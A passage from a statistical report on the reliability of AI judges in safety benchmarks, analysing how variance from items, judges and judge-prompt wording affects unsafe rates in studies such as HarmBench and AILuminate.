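REML can still use the remaining scores when some are missing. Kishore deleted 3% of the ratings at random, and no component changed by more than 0.001. In practice, scores are often missing less randomly. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Louis Yiven Zhu asked a judge to score 210 answers to 15 science questions, and 30 of the outputs could not be parsed. Two questions had no usable scores for any of their 14 answers. Zhu had also dropped a model from an earlier pilot because 17 of its 40 calls ended in a refusal.

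Refusals are a particular problem for safety scores. If a judge refuses to process the most harmful answers, the remaining items are more alike than the full set, and the item component is underestimated. REML can't correct for this unless the remaining scores predict which ones are missing. Evaluators should report the failure rate for each judge, judge prompt and language, and could refit the model twice, counting every failure first as safe and then as unsafe. Zhu calculated a similar bound for a judge's error rate, which rose from 4.7% to 18.3% when every unparsed verdict counted as an error.

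Repeated runs can also look complete when they are not. *Ask Which, Not How Good* sent its calls through a service that stored replies. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were exact copies of earlier ones, so the estimated run-to-run variance was zero. The author noticed only because the log recorded an identifier for each response.

### Negative estimates

The estimate of a variance component can be negative, even though a true variance cannot. If the judges' mean square in the hand-worked example had been 0.2 instead of 1.333, the estimated judge component would have been (0.2 − 0.333) / 4 = −0.033. Negative estimates often occur when the true component is close to zero. They are more likely in a four-facet design because the formula for one main effect adds and subtracts eight mean squares, each with its own sampling error.

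Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero, as *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* did before calculating its coefficients. This makes the estimates slightly too high on average, because it raises the negative estimates without lowering any overestimates. To avoid this bias in the total error, *Ask Which, Not How Good* keeps the negative value in that calculation, where it can offset overestimates elsewhere, and reports zero only when listing shares of variance.

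REML in lme4 restricts variance estimates to zero or above, and lme4 reports a "singular fit" when an estimate is exactly zero. A component estimated at zero may still be positive but too small to detect with the study's data. In Messing's data on political ideology, for example, the estimate for prompt wording on a five-point scale was 0.000, with an interval reaching 0.018. Zero estimates can also make a design look more precise than it is. When Messing estimated the components from a pilot-sized subset of the same data, several small ones were estimated at zero, and the projected error variance was about 26% too low.

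### Safe-or-unsafe verdicts

Evaluators can apply the same arithmetic to verdicts coded as 0 and 1. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that the method of moments requires only random sampling of the facets, not normally distributed scores. Using 0/1 verdicts gives a *linear probability model*, in which each effect adds or subtracts percentage points. The model can predict probabilities below 0% or above 100%. It also assumes equal noise for every item, although verdicts on borderline answers are noisier.

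A *logistic mixed model* avoids both problems by adding the effects on the log-odds scale, where log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of an unsafe verdict to the probability of a safe one. The scale affects what counts as an interaction. Suppose that judge B's log-odds are always one unit higher than judge A's. If judge A flags a clearly safe answer 1% of the time and a borderline answer 50% of the time, judge B flags them 2.7% and 73% of the time, respectively. In the logistic model the judges differ only in severity, but in the linear model part of this difference becomes item-by-judge interaction, because the gap between the judges is 1.7 percentage points on the first answer and 23 on the second.

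Messing fitted both models to safety verdicts, 94% of which were "safe". The item-by-judge interaction accounted for 44% of the variance in the linear model and 87% in the logistic one. These are shares of the variance in single verdicts, so the 44% is a different quantity from the similar figure quoted earlier for Messing's judge panel.

Part of the jump comes from how the logistic model defines noise. Its residual variance is always π²/3, or about 3.3. In Messing's results this is only 1.8% of the total, which implies a standard deviation of nearly 13 log-odds units for the interaction. A shift of that size would turn a 50% chance of an unsafe verdict into near certainty. The standard deviation is probably this large because each judge almost always repeated its verdict on the same item, and a rate of exactly 0% or 100% corresponds to infinite log-odds. The 87% therefore partly reflects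 how consistent each judge was with itself.

Messing concludes that the linear model did not create the item-by-judge disagreement, which is reasonable because this interaction is the largest component in both models. Messing also writes that the components keep the same ranking, but run-to-run noise falls from second place to fourth.

To estimate the error in an unsafe rate, evaluators need variance components on the probability scale, which is why Messing keeps the linear model. However, Messing considers that model adequate when the rate is between 30% and 70%, and the paper's simulations did not test rates below 10% or above 90%. A 94% safe rate is outside both ranges. One solution is to fit the logistic model, use it to simulate the probability of an unsafe verdict for many new items and judges, and then decompose those probabilities as Stanford AIMS Lab describes. The resulting components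 are on the probability scale, and the simulated probabilities stay between 0% and 100%. The components still apply only to systems with a similar unsafe rate.

Scores on a short scale can have similar problems, such as judge C's predicted score of 5.667. Kishore recommends checking the results against an ordinal model, which treats the scores as ordered categories without assuming equal steps between them.

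### The cost of few levels

A study with thousands of verdicts may still contain only three judges or three phrasings of the instructions, and the precision of a main effect's estimate depends mostly on that small number. Zhu simulated studies in which one judge scored 210 responses under three phrasings of its instructions. Three phrasings leave two degrees of freedom for estimating the phrasing component, however many responses the judge scores.

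In one scenario the judge was deterministic, so its score for a response changed only when the phrasing did. Over 200 simulated studies, the estimates of phrasing variance averaged 0.177, close to the true value of 0.175, but had a standard deviation of 0.183. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the dependability coefficient for a single phrasing were 0.667 and 0.988. A team that ran one such study could therefore conclude either that phrasing hardly mattered or that it caused a third of the variance.

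Standard theory predicts this spread. When effects are normally distributed and residual noise is negligible, the estimated variance follows a scaled chi-squared distribution, which gives the following ranges.

| Levels in the study | Degrees of freedom | Middle 90% of estimates, relative to the true variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.004 to 3.8 times |
| 3 | 2 | 0.05 to 3.0 times |
| 5 | 4 | 0.18 to 2.4 times |
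| 10 | 9 | 0.37 to 1.9 times |
| 20 | 19 | 0.53 to 1.6 times |

The distribution is also lopsided. With three levels, about 63% of studies underestimate the variance, and a minority overestimate it by a lot.

An evaluator runs only one pilot, and its estimate can be far from the average over many pilots. This qualifies Messing's advice that a pilot with three wordings gives "usable component estimates". The advice rests on simulations in which the average error was below 4%, which agrees with Zhu's result that the estimates are right on average.

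Interactions with items are much easier to estimate. In Kishore's data, with 120 texts and three models, the text-by-model component has 119 × 2 = 238 degrees of freedom. Its estimate was 0.154, with a 95% interval from 0.126 to 0.191. The main effect of models had only two degrees of freedom, and its estimate of 0.077 had an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Kishore suggests using six to ten wordings, since they are easy to add. Suitable judges are scarcer, so an evaluator may have to treat them as fixed.

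### Bootstrap intervals and Bayesian models

Because the estimates are so lopsided, an interval of plus or minus two standard errors around the estimate works badly and can include negative variances. A *parametric bootstrap* avoids this. The analyst simulates a new data set from the fitted model, with new random items, judges and wordings, and re-estimates the components. After several hundred repetitions, the middle 95% of the estimates forms the interval. In Messing's simulations, when facets had about three levels, ordinary 95% intervals for the average score contained the true value only 80 to 90% of the time. The parametric bootstrap raised this to about 95%.

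Resampling the observed data is simpler but can leave out part of the uncertainty. The code from AIMS Foundations resamples the subjects, such as the systems under test, but keeps the same items in every draw, so its intervals leave out the uncertainty from the choice of items. Resampling the judges as well helps little when there are only three, because 78% of the draws would repeat a judge, and those draws tend to understate how much judges vary.

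A *Bayesian hierarchical model* uses the same equation but adds a prior distribution for each variance component, which describes the values that are plausible before the analyst sees the data. The model produces a range of plausible values for each component, which the analyst can carry through to the standard error of the unsafe rate. Messing notes that a half-t prior, which allows only positive values and gives some weight to large ones, avoids estimates of exactly zero. A prior could also draw on earlier studies of similar judges. With only three judges, the data contain little information about the judge component, so the prior can strongly influence the results. Refitting the model with a different prior shows how much.

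## Variance from items and from judges

Messing's G study of AILuminate varied items, judges and judge prompts, but not language. The largest variance component was disagreement between judges about particular answers.

### Messing's G study of AILuminate

Messing took 36 requests from the benchmark's public demonstration set, three for each of the 12 hazard categories, and sent them to four chatbots (GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1). Dropping three refusals left 141 items. Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) classified every item as safe or unsafe under five wordings of the judge prompt and three temperatures, with eight repeats of each combination. This produced 360 verdicts per item, or 50,760 in total, and cost about $12.

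| Source | Share of the variance in one verdict |
|---|---|
| Item × judge | 44% |
| Remainder, including run-to-run noise | 28% |
| Items within a hazard category | 18% |
| Hazard categories | 4% |
| Item × judge prompt | 4% |
| All other terms, including the main effects of judge, judge prompt and temperature | about 2% |

The item-by-judge share is large (43.9% before rounding) and the judges' main effect is small because the judges flagged similar numbers of answers but not the same ones. Suppose two judges each flag 6 of 100 answers as unsafe, so they do not differ in severity. All the variance comes from the items if they flag the same six answers, but most of it is item-by-judge interaction if only two of the six are the same.

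Messing's variance components imply an overlap about that small. The correlation between two judges' average verdicts on the same answers is the item variance divided by the sum of the item and item-by-judge variances, or 22 / (22 + 44) = 0.33. If two judges each flag 6% of answers, the second would also flag about two of every six answers the first flags.

According to Messing, this disagreement came from borderline answers, about 6% of the total, where the judges differed over whether a refusal was adequate. For example, an answer might decline to help but still reveal part of the information. Six percent of 141 is eight or nine answers, so the largest component in the study depends on very few items.

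The judges also agreed only approximately on the overall rate. Messing's figures imply that the main effects of judge and temperature together account for less than 1% of the variance in one verdict. At a 6% unsafe rate, that is still a standard deviation of up to about two percentage points, or a third of the rate. Messing calculated the usual 95% interval for each of the 45 combinations of judge, judge prompt and temperature. Only 80% of these intervals contained the average over all combinations.

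### Does one weak judge explain the disagreement?

To test whether one unusual judge accounted for the large item-by-judge interaction, Messing refitted the model leaving out each judge in turn. The item-by-judge share ranged from 33% to 45% and was always one of the two largest components, so no single judge was responsible.

The three judges also differed in capability, and the weaker ones might have made more mistakes. Messing therefore had three sets of judges score the same 24 items: the original three, three closed frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and three open-weight models (GPT-oss-120b, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v3.2). Each set produced 3,240 verdicts. The last row of the table applies the correlation formula above to Messing's shares.

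| | Original judges, 141 items | Original judges, 24 items | Closed frontier, 24 items | Open-weight, 24 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items, including hazard categories | 22% | 52% | 26% | 47% |
| Item × judge | 44% | 24% | 61% | 28% |
| Remainder, including noise | 28% | 18% | 9% | 24% |
| Judge main effect | under 1% | 0.1% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Implied correlation between judges | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.62 |

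The frontier judges changed their verdicts least between runs but disagreed with each other most. Messing concludes that the disagreement is genuine and not caused by unequal capability. The result is evidence against unequal capability as the cause, since judges that were stronger and closer in capability did not agree more.

But 24 items are too few to show that frontier judges generally disagree more than other judges. The original judges' interaction share was 44% on the full set and 24% on the smaller one. Most of that change probably comes from which borderline answers the smaller set happened to include, and chance could have raised or lowered the frontier figure in the same way.

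### Severity matters more in some tasks

The same three judges also scored 150 chatbot responses for political ideology. When they rated how conservative each response was on a five-point scale, differences between items made up 72% of the variance and item-by-judge interaction 13%. Differences in the judges' severity accounted for only 1.7%.

When the judges instead compared two responses and picked one, the interaction rose to 30% and the judges' main effect to 21%. Across prompts and temperatures, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose response A 5 to 15% of the time, GPT-4o 22 to 34%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash 55 to 71%. Much of this was probably position bias, because the judges as a group chose response B 66% of the time even after Messing balanced the order. Messing calls the average of the three judges' rates "a numerical average of three incompatible answers" and excludes it from the comparison of confidence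 intervals. The judges' main effect was small in the safety data, but it may not be small with other scoring methods, even with the same judges.

### Hazard categories and borderline items

An answer's hazard category is a weak predictor of whether it will be flagged, since items varied over four times as much within categories as between them. The categories differed much more in how stable the verdicts were, with residual variance ranging from 0.001 for specialised advice to 0.033 for sex crimes. A single noise figure for the whole benchmark therefore overstates the noise in some categories and understates it in others.

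However, each category contained at most 12 answers, so one or two answers with evenly split verdicts (variance 0.25) would be enough to produce the figure for sex crimes. A different set of three requests might have put another category at the top.

Unstable verdicts can also identify responses that need human review. Messing tested this on a separate set of 50 responses about state institutions. Nine people had judged which country each response portrayed more favourably, and three AI judges classified the same responses under 45 combinations of judge, judge prompt and temperature. The more a response's verdicts varied across these combinations, the less often they matched the human majority (*r* = −0.68, 95% interval −0.80 to −0.51). Agreement with the majority was 100% for the most stable third of the responses, 79% for the middle third and 55% for the least stable third.

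This correlation is partly arithmetic, because when verdicts split evenly between two options, about half must differ from the human majority. The 100% agreement for stable verdicts is more informative, because those verdicts could have been consistently wrong. Individual people often disagreed on these political judgements (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38), so the result may not carry over to safety judgements.

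### Human and AI raters of writing

In an earlier study, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao compared the judge facet for people and AI models directly. They collected 120 texts from 30 university students of Chinese, each of whom wrote two stories and two email replies. Two trained human raters and seven AI raters, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored every text from 0 to 6. The AI raters received the official scoring guide and sample answers. The study varied students, tasks and raters, but not the wording of the instructions or the language.

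| Variance component | Stories: human | Stories: AI | Emails: human | Emails: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (the signal) | 0.286 | 0.345 | 0.504 | 0.345 |
| Rater | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.096 | 0.000 |
| Student × rater | 0.059 | 0.094 | 0.054 | 0.021 |
| Task × rater | 0.000 | 0.070 | 0.004 | 0.188 |
| Remainder | 0.068 | 0.311 | 0.088 | 0.396 |

The AI raters differed less than the human raters in overall severity, but their remainder, which includes both noise and disagreement about particular texts, was about four and a half times as large. As in Messing's safety data, the AI raters' average scores were similar, but their scores on single texts differed much more.

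With two raters and two tasks of each type, the generalizability coefficient was .81 for human raters and .71 for AI raters. Mixed panels were more reliable than AI panels of the same size. For example, one human and two AI raters were more reliable than three AI raters. For the emails, however, adding a second AI rater to a panel of one human and one AI rater lowered reliability. The panel's score was a simple average, so the second AI rater reduced the human rater's weight from a half to a third.

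The human severity figures come from only two people, and the AI raters are now old, so the size of the gap may not apply to current models. The email result still shows that adding a judge that is noisier than the others can make an average worse.

### Why judges are not independent draws

Treating judges as a random facet assumes that each new judge is an independent draw from a universe of judges. But judges' errors are likely to be correlated, because AI companies train their models on much of the same text and judges may misread an ambiguous rubric in the same way.

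Define a judge's error as the difference between its score and the correct score. Suppose each judge's errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error of *n* judges is then the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right]$$

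Adding judges shrinks only the second term in the brackets, so the error variance cannot fall below ρσ². *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) derives the same result for panels of AI judges.

Suppose judges score harmfulness from 1 to 5, each with an error variance of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. The average of three judges' scores then has an error variance of 0.4 + 0.6 / 3 = 0.60.

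| Judges | Error variance if ρ = 0.4 | Error variance if independent | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 2.1 |
| Unlimited | 0.40 | 0 | 2.5 |

A G study based only on verdicts can't estimate ρ. In the score model, an item's effect is its average over all judges, so any error that the judges share becomes part of the item effect. If every judge misses a coded threat, their verdicts agree, so there is no item-by-judge interaction for that answer. An analyst who wants to tell answers apart would count the shared error as signal. To measure the shared error, the evaluator needs correct labels from another source.

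The floor of ρσ² applies to the score of a single answer. When an evaluator averages over many answers to get an unsafe rate, the judges' shared errors tend to cancel out unless most go in the same direction.

### Measured error correlations

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

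The ambiguous items among these do not explain most of the correlation. A judge could be "wrong" on them by siding with a large minority of people, but on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. Rewording the judge prompt barely changed the result, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation to 0.46.

Other tasks gave similar figures. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, measured a correlation of 0.36 among 21 judge configurations, equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Acharya and colleagues found correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 judges, but these are less comparable because they are between raw scores. Raw scores would correlate highly even if the judges' errors were independent, because all judges give good answers higher scores. A measure closer to shared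 error, based on whether two judges came close to the reference score on the same answers, gave 0.45 to 0.53.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) checked whether the correlation predicts how well a panel performs. For single-model panels, predictions that assumed independent votes missed the actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points on one data set and 9.3 on another. Allowing for the correlation reduced these errors to 0.8 and 0.4 points.

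Choosing judges from different companies may help, but the evidence is mixed. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Kohli found a much smaller gap (about 0.44 against 0.39), and the three most correlated pairs all came from different families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. *SynthAVE* counted different prompts as separate judges, which may explain part of its larger gap. Evaluators should therefore measure the correlation between the judges they plan to use instead of inferring it from which companies made them.

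### When every judge misses the same harm

In safety evaluation, the most serious shared error is for every judge to pass a harmful answer as safe. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, studied the equivalent problem in fact-checking by giving three small judges false claims made by altering true statements. In two sets of 300 false claims, the correlations between the judges' misses were 0.40 and 0.37. All three judges accepted the same false claim 3 times as often as expected if their errors were independent in one set, and 18 times as often in the other.

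The ratio can be this large because independent judges would rarely all fail together. If two judges each miss 10% of unsafe answers and their errors are independent, both will miss about 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.37, both will miss 4.3%. Sending only disputed answers to a human reviewer would not catch these cases, since the judges agree on them. When Zhou and Lin gave the same judges a trusted reference text for each claim, unanimous acceptance of false claims fell to zero.

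Health-related tasks show similar patterns. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors by one judge on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. Three other judges repeated those errors in 56% of their verdicts, compared with the 28% expected if the judges erred independently. By contrast, *aipsy-judge* (2026), which concerns the psychological safety of chatbots, describes a panel in which one judge consistently overlooked serious failures. Averaging the scores with equal weights left part of that judge's leniency in the result.

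Estimating ρ for safety verdicts requires a sample of answers with trusted labels. Kohli's estimates settled after about 200 items, but a safety evaluator would probably need more. At an unsafe rate of 6%, 200 answers would include only about 12 unsafe ones, too few to show whether the judges miss the same harms. Adding unsafe answers would take less labelling than adding thousands of ordinary ones.

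## Variance from the wording of the judge prompt

In Messing's safety data, the wording of the judge prompt accounted for only about 5% of the variance in a single verdict. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, found that rewording the judge prompt could nearly triple a system's unsafe rate. The two results are compatible, mainly because the first is a share of the variance in single verdicts and the second is a change in a system's unsafe rate.

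### Zhang's twelve judge prompts

Zhang sent the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, once to each of six AI systems. A single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then classified the answers under twelve judge prompts, which produced 28,812 judgments. Zhang excluded the 4.6% of judgments that software could not parse. The main experiment varied items, systems and judge prompts, but not judges or languages.

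The prompts followed a two-by-two design. Half told the judge to split each answer into claims and check them one by one, and the rest asked for a single overall assessment. Half gave the judge an expert role, such as "senior AI safety evaluator", and the rest gave it no role. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of the four combinations. All twelve prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the requested behaviour.

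The largest changes were in the unsafe rate of DeepSeek V3.

| Procedure | Role | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim | Expert | 15.3% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Claim by claim | None | 21.1% | 17.8% | 35.1% |
| Whole answer | Expert | 29.0% | 23.0% | 37.4% |
| Whole answer | None | 31.8% | 20.3% | 37.5% |

The highest and lowest rates differ by 24.2 points (95% interval 20.4 to 28.7), or roughly 97 of the 400 answers. Changing only the surface wording shifted the rate by up to 20.1 points, in the first row. In the last row, the rate was 20.3% when the prompt began "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation" and 37.5% when it began "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric".

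The two features that Zhang varied on purpose had less effect. Across all six systems, the average unsafe rate was 13.6% for whole-answer prompts and 10.7% for claim-by-claim prompts. The rate was 12.9% without an expert role and 11.4% with one.

For DeepSeek V3, wording 3 gave the highest rate and wording 2 the lowest in every row. Zhang suggests that wording 3 made the judge stricter by describing it as a "seasoned content safety specialist". This can't be the full explanation, because the prompts without a role show the same pattern. If the twelve wordings were unrelated, the same order would appear in all four rows by chance only about 1 time in 216. Wordings with the same number may therefore share some other feature, perhaps in the message that follows the opening instruction. In that case, the twelve prompts may provide little more information about the variance due to wording than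 three independent prompts would.

### Which systems and answers changed

The stricter wordings affected some systems more than others. GPT-4.1's unsafe rate varied by 2.1 points across the twelve prompts, while GLM-5's varied by 18.6. As a result, the gap between DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 was 10.1 points under one prompt and 32.3 under another. The score model represents this unequal effect as an interaction between system and judge prompt.

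The order of the systems was more stable. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under every prompt, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or joint lowest. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, averaged 0.89 across pairs of prompts.

Zhang also resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times and recorded how often at least two of the twelve prompts led to different conclusions about which of two systems was safer. This happened in 83.6% of the resamples for GLM-5 versus Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 67.9% for Kimi K2.5 versus Claude Sonnet 4.6. These percentages are high partly because a resample counts even if only one prompt differs from the other eleven. In the original data, GLM-5 looked less safe than Sonnet under nine prompts and tied with it under one. Sonnet looked less safe under the other two, by 1.8 and 0.2 points. Two randomly chosen prompts would usually have ranked this pair the same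 way.

Most of the sensitivity came from one type of request.

| HarmBench category | Requests | Range of unsafe rates across the 12 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 39.6 points |
| Misinformation | 65 | 5.4 points |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 4.3 points |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 3.5 points |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 3.1 points |
| General harm | 22 | 1.6 points |
| Harassment | 25 | 0 points |

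Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so a 39.6-point change in that category moves the overall rate by 9.9 points. The overall rate for the six systems together varied by 11.9 points. For the other 300 requests, the ranges in the table imply a change of at most 3.5 points. These figures are approximate because Zhang's category averages imply an overall unsafe rate of 9.4%, while the rates for the twelve prompts average 12.2%.

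Zhang attributes the copyright result to answers whose harmfulness is open to interpretation, such as paraphrases of protected text. The definition of harm probably contributed too. "Specific, actionable information" describes instructions for a crime better than song lyrics, so it was unclear how the rule applied to them. A benchmark without copyright requests would probably be much less sensitive to wording.

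The zero for harassment is weak evidence of stability. The judge flagged no harassment answers under any prompt, so the experiment couldn't show whether wording affects verdicts on answers that contain harassment.

### The same prompts divided among three judges

In a supplementary experiment, Zhang divided the twelve prompts among three judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used wordings 1 and 2 of the claim-by-claim prompts, MiniMax M2 used wordings 1 and 2 of the whole-answer prompts, and GLM-5 used every version of wording 3. The average Cohen's kappa between configurations (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) was 0.62 when Sonnet used all the prompts and 0.47 when the three judges split them. The average tau fell from 0.89 to 0.74.

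Because no two judges used the same prompt, these results alone cannot separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the wording. GLM-5 flagged 14.2% of answers, compared with 8.6% for MiniMax M2 and 7.9% for Sonnet, but its higher rate may be due to the wordings it received, which had also made Sonnet strictest.

The main experiment allows a fairer comparison because Sonnet used all twelve prompts there. Averaged over the six systems, Sonnet's rate was 17.0% with GLM-5's prompts and 11.6% with MiniMax M2's. GLM-5 and MiniMax M2 were each about three points more lenient than Sonnet under the same wording. Sonnet's rate differed by about nine points between its prompts in the supplement and those given to GLM-5. In this experiment, wording affected the overall rate more than the choice of judge did.

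### A small share of one verdict, most of the error in a rate

The rates for DeepSeek V3 show how Zhang's results can be consistent with Messing's. The calculation is this report's, not Zhang's. The twelve rates have a mean of 26.2% and a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points, so their variance is 0.088² = 0.0077. At that mean, the variance of a single safe-or-unsafe verdict is 0.262 × 0.738 = 0.19. Wording therefore accounts for about 4% of the variance in single verdicts (0.0077 / 0.19).

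Averaging 400 verdicts under one judge prompt leaves the variance from the prompt's wording unchanged and divides the rest of the variance by 400.

| Source | Variance of one verdict | Error variance of the average of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.0077 (4%) | 0.0077 (94%) |
| Everything else | 0.186 (96%) | 0.0005 (6%) |

The standard error of the unsafe rate is about 9 points, compared with 2.2 from the usual formula. The spread of the twelve rates also includes a little item-level noise, but removing it would lower the 4% to no less than 3.7%. DeepSeek V3 is the extreme case; for GPT-4.1, the same calculation attributes to wording about 0.1% of the variance in one verdict and at most a third of the error in the average.

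This explains why a small percentage can accompany a large change in the rate, but it doesn't fully reconcile the two studies. Messing also broke down the variance of the average, and the main effect of wording was still below 0.5%. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the number of judges. Zhang used only one judge, so Zhang's results combine the main effect of wording with the interaction between wording and judge. Messing used three judges and could separate the two effects. The interaction accounted for 12.4% of the variance of the average, even after averaging over five wordings and three judges.

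For one wording and one judge, Messing's figures imply that this interaction is about 1.1% of the variance in a single verdict. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points in one judge's unsafe rate, which is large for a rate of only 6%. Relative to the unsafe rate, it is similar to the spread for DeepSeek V3. Messing's main effect of wording is small because a rewording that made one judge stricter tended to make another more lenient, so the changes largely cancelled out in the average.

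A developer can exploit a benchmark that always uses the same judge and wording, for example by submitting many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. In Messing's simulation with Chatbot Arena data, noise alone raised the expected rating of the best of 27 versions by 56 points when one judge used one wording. Averaging over five wordings reduced the gain to 46 points, and averaging over three judges as well reduced it to 32.

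Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote four of Messing's five wordings by paraphrasing an original instruction. Messing warns that such paraphrases may be more alike than prompts written independently by different researchers, and therefore treats the estimates of wording variance as a lower bound.

### Item response models of judge prompts

A G study estimates how much wordings vary in general. To find out what is different about a particular wording, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a model from educational testing. Item response theory usually relates a student's ability to the chance of answering each exam question correctly. Choi and colleagues treat the answer being judged as the student and each version of the judge prompt as an exam question. The probability that item *i* gets a score of at least *k* under judge prompt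 *p* is

$$P(X_{ip} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_i - \beta_{pk})}}$$

Here θ is the underlying quality of the answer, which is the same under every wording. Each wording has its own thresholds, β, which set how good an answer must be to reach each score, and its own discrimination, α, which measures how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones.

For a safe-or-unsafe verdict, θ can stand for harmfulness, and there is only one threshold. The table gives the probability of an unsafe verdict under three invented wordings.

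| Harmfulness of the answer (θ) | Original wording (α = 2, β = 1) | Lower threshold (α = 2, β = 0.5) | Lower discrimination (α = 0.5, β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 27% | 38% |
| 1 | 50% | 73% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 95% | 62% |

The lower threshold makes the judge stricter with every answer, while lower discrimination makes it stricter with mild answers and more lenient with harmful ones. In a G study, the first change would appear mostly as a main effect of wording and the second as an interaction between item and wording. The variance components would not show which wording was responsible, or that it had made the judge worse at telling mild answers from harmful ones.

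Choi and colleagues tested seven judges on summaries, dialogue, chatbot responses and generated images. They compared each original prompt with three small variations: one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with five words replaced by synonyms. For each wording, they calculated how much the estimated quality varied among answers that received the same score. They measured stability by the coefficient of variation of this quantity across wordings (its standard deviation divided by its mean) and considered values below 0.10 acceptable.

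No judge was acceptable on every criterion. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.04 for the relevance of summaries but 0.92 for their factual consistency, even though one prompt asked it to rate both. On the image tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored at least 1.00 throughout, yet its *marginal reliability* was between 0.92 and 0.94. Marginal reliability is the share of variance in the estimated qualities that is not due to estimation uncertainty. Choi and colleagues conclude that a judge can order images reliably under one fixed prompt and still be sensitive to its wording.

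That conclusion needs some caution, because the model estimates each image's quality from all four versions of the prompt together, and all four scores come from the same judge. If that judge consistently overrates a certain kind of image, the error becomes part of θ and the reliability stays high. The stability measure compares how precisely the wordings group similar answers, so a wording that is simply stricter could still pass. An evaluator who needs an unsafe rate should also compare the thresholds.

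Defining the criteria in more detail usually made the dialogue scores more stable. GPT-4o's coefficient for the naturalness of a reply fell from 0.28 to 0.10, and to 0.01 when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. Asking for reasoning helped less consistently across judges. Adding it to the detailed prompt raised the coefficient on all five criteria for Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B. The judges were rating quality, so the results may not apply to safety verdicts.

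Item response models complement a G study but cannot replace it. A D study requires an estimate of how much scores would vary across untested wordings, and the version used by Choi and colleagues does not provide one because it fits separate parameters to each wording tested. Kishore recommends using generalizability theory to plan the measurement and a related model, many-facet Rasch measurement, to find individual prompts or judges that produce unusual scores.

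### Building a defensible set of wordings

The estimated variance depends on which wordings the evaluator includes. Kishore warns that rewordings that change the rubric inflate the error, while near-identical ones hide it. The evaluator should therefore settle the rubric, including how it applies to difficult cases, before writing alternative prompts. For HarmBench, that would mean deciding whether a close paraphrase of a song counts as a copyright violation.

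The wordings should then differ only in ways that don't affect what counts as unsafe, such as the role given to the judge. Kishore would also vary the output format, which Messing keeps fixed. One of Messing's experiments shows the risk of varying it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, four wordings of the instructions to the tested models gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth left out the request to answer with a letter, so the output limit cut off many replies. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance in the average from 2.7% to 70%. Evaluators who vary the format should first check that their software can read every version equally well.

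Changes to the judging procedure need separate treatment from changes in wording, because asking for a claim-by-claim assessment gives the judge a different task from asking for one overall verdict. An evaluator could therefore analyse Zhang's two procedures as separate designs. Choi and colleagues are stricter and regard even a full-sentence paraphrase as a new instrument. That standard is too narrow for estimating how much a score depends on who wrote the prompt, because different people rarely write the same sentences.

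Kishore recommends that two experts confirm the wordings are equivalent before data collection begins. Several people should write the wordings independently, to avoid the similarity that Messing describes, and the set should include the original benchmark prompt. Combining the varied features systematically also helps. For example, two roles, two rubric orders and two styles of opening instruction make eight prompts, from which the evaluator can estimate the effect of each feature.

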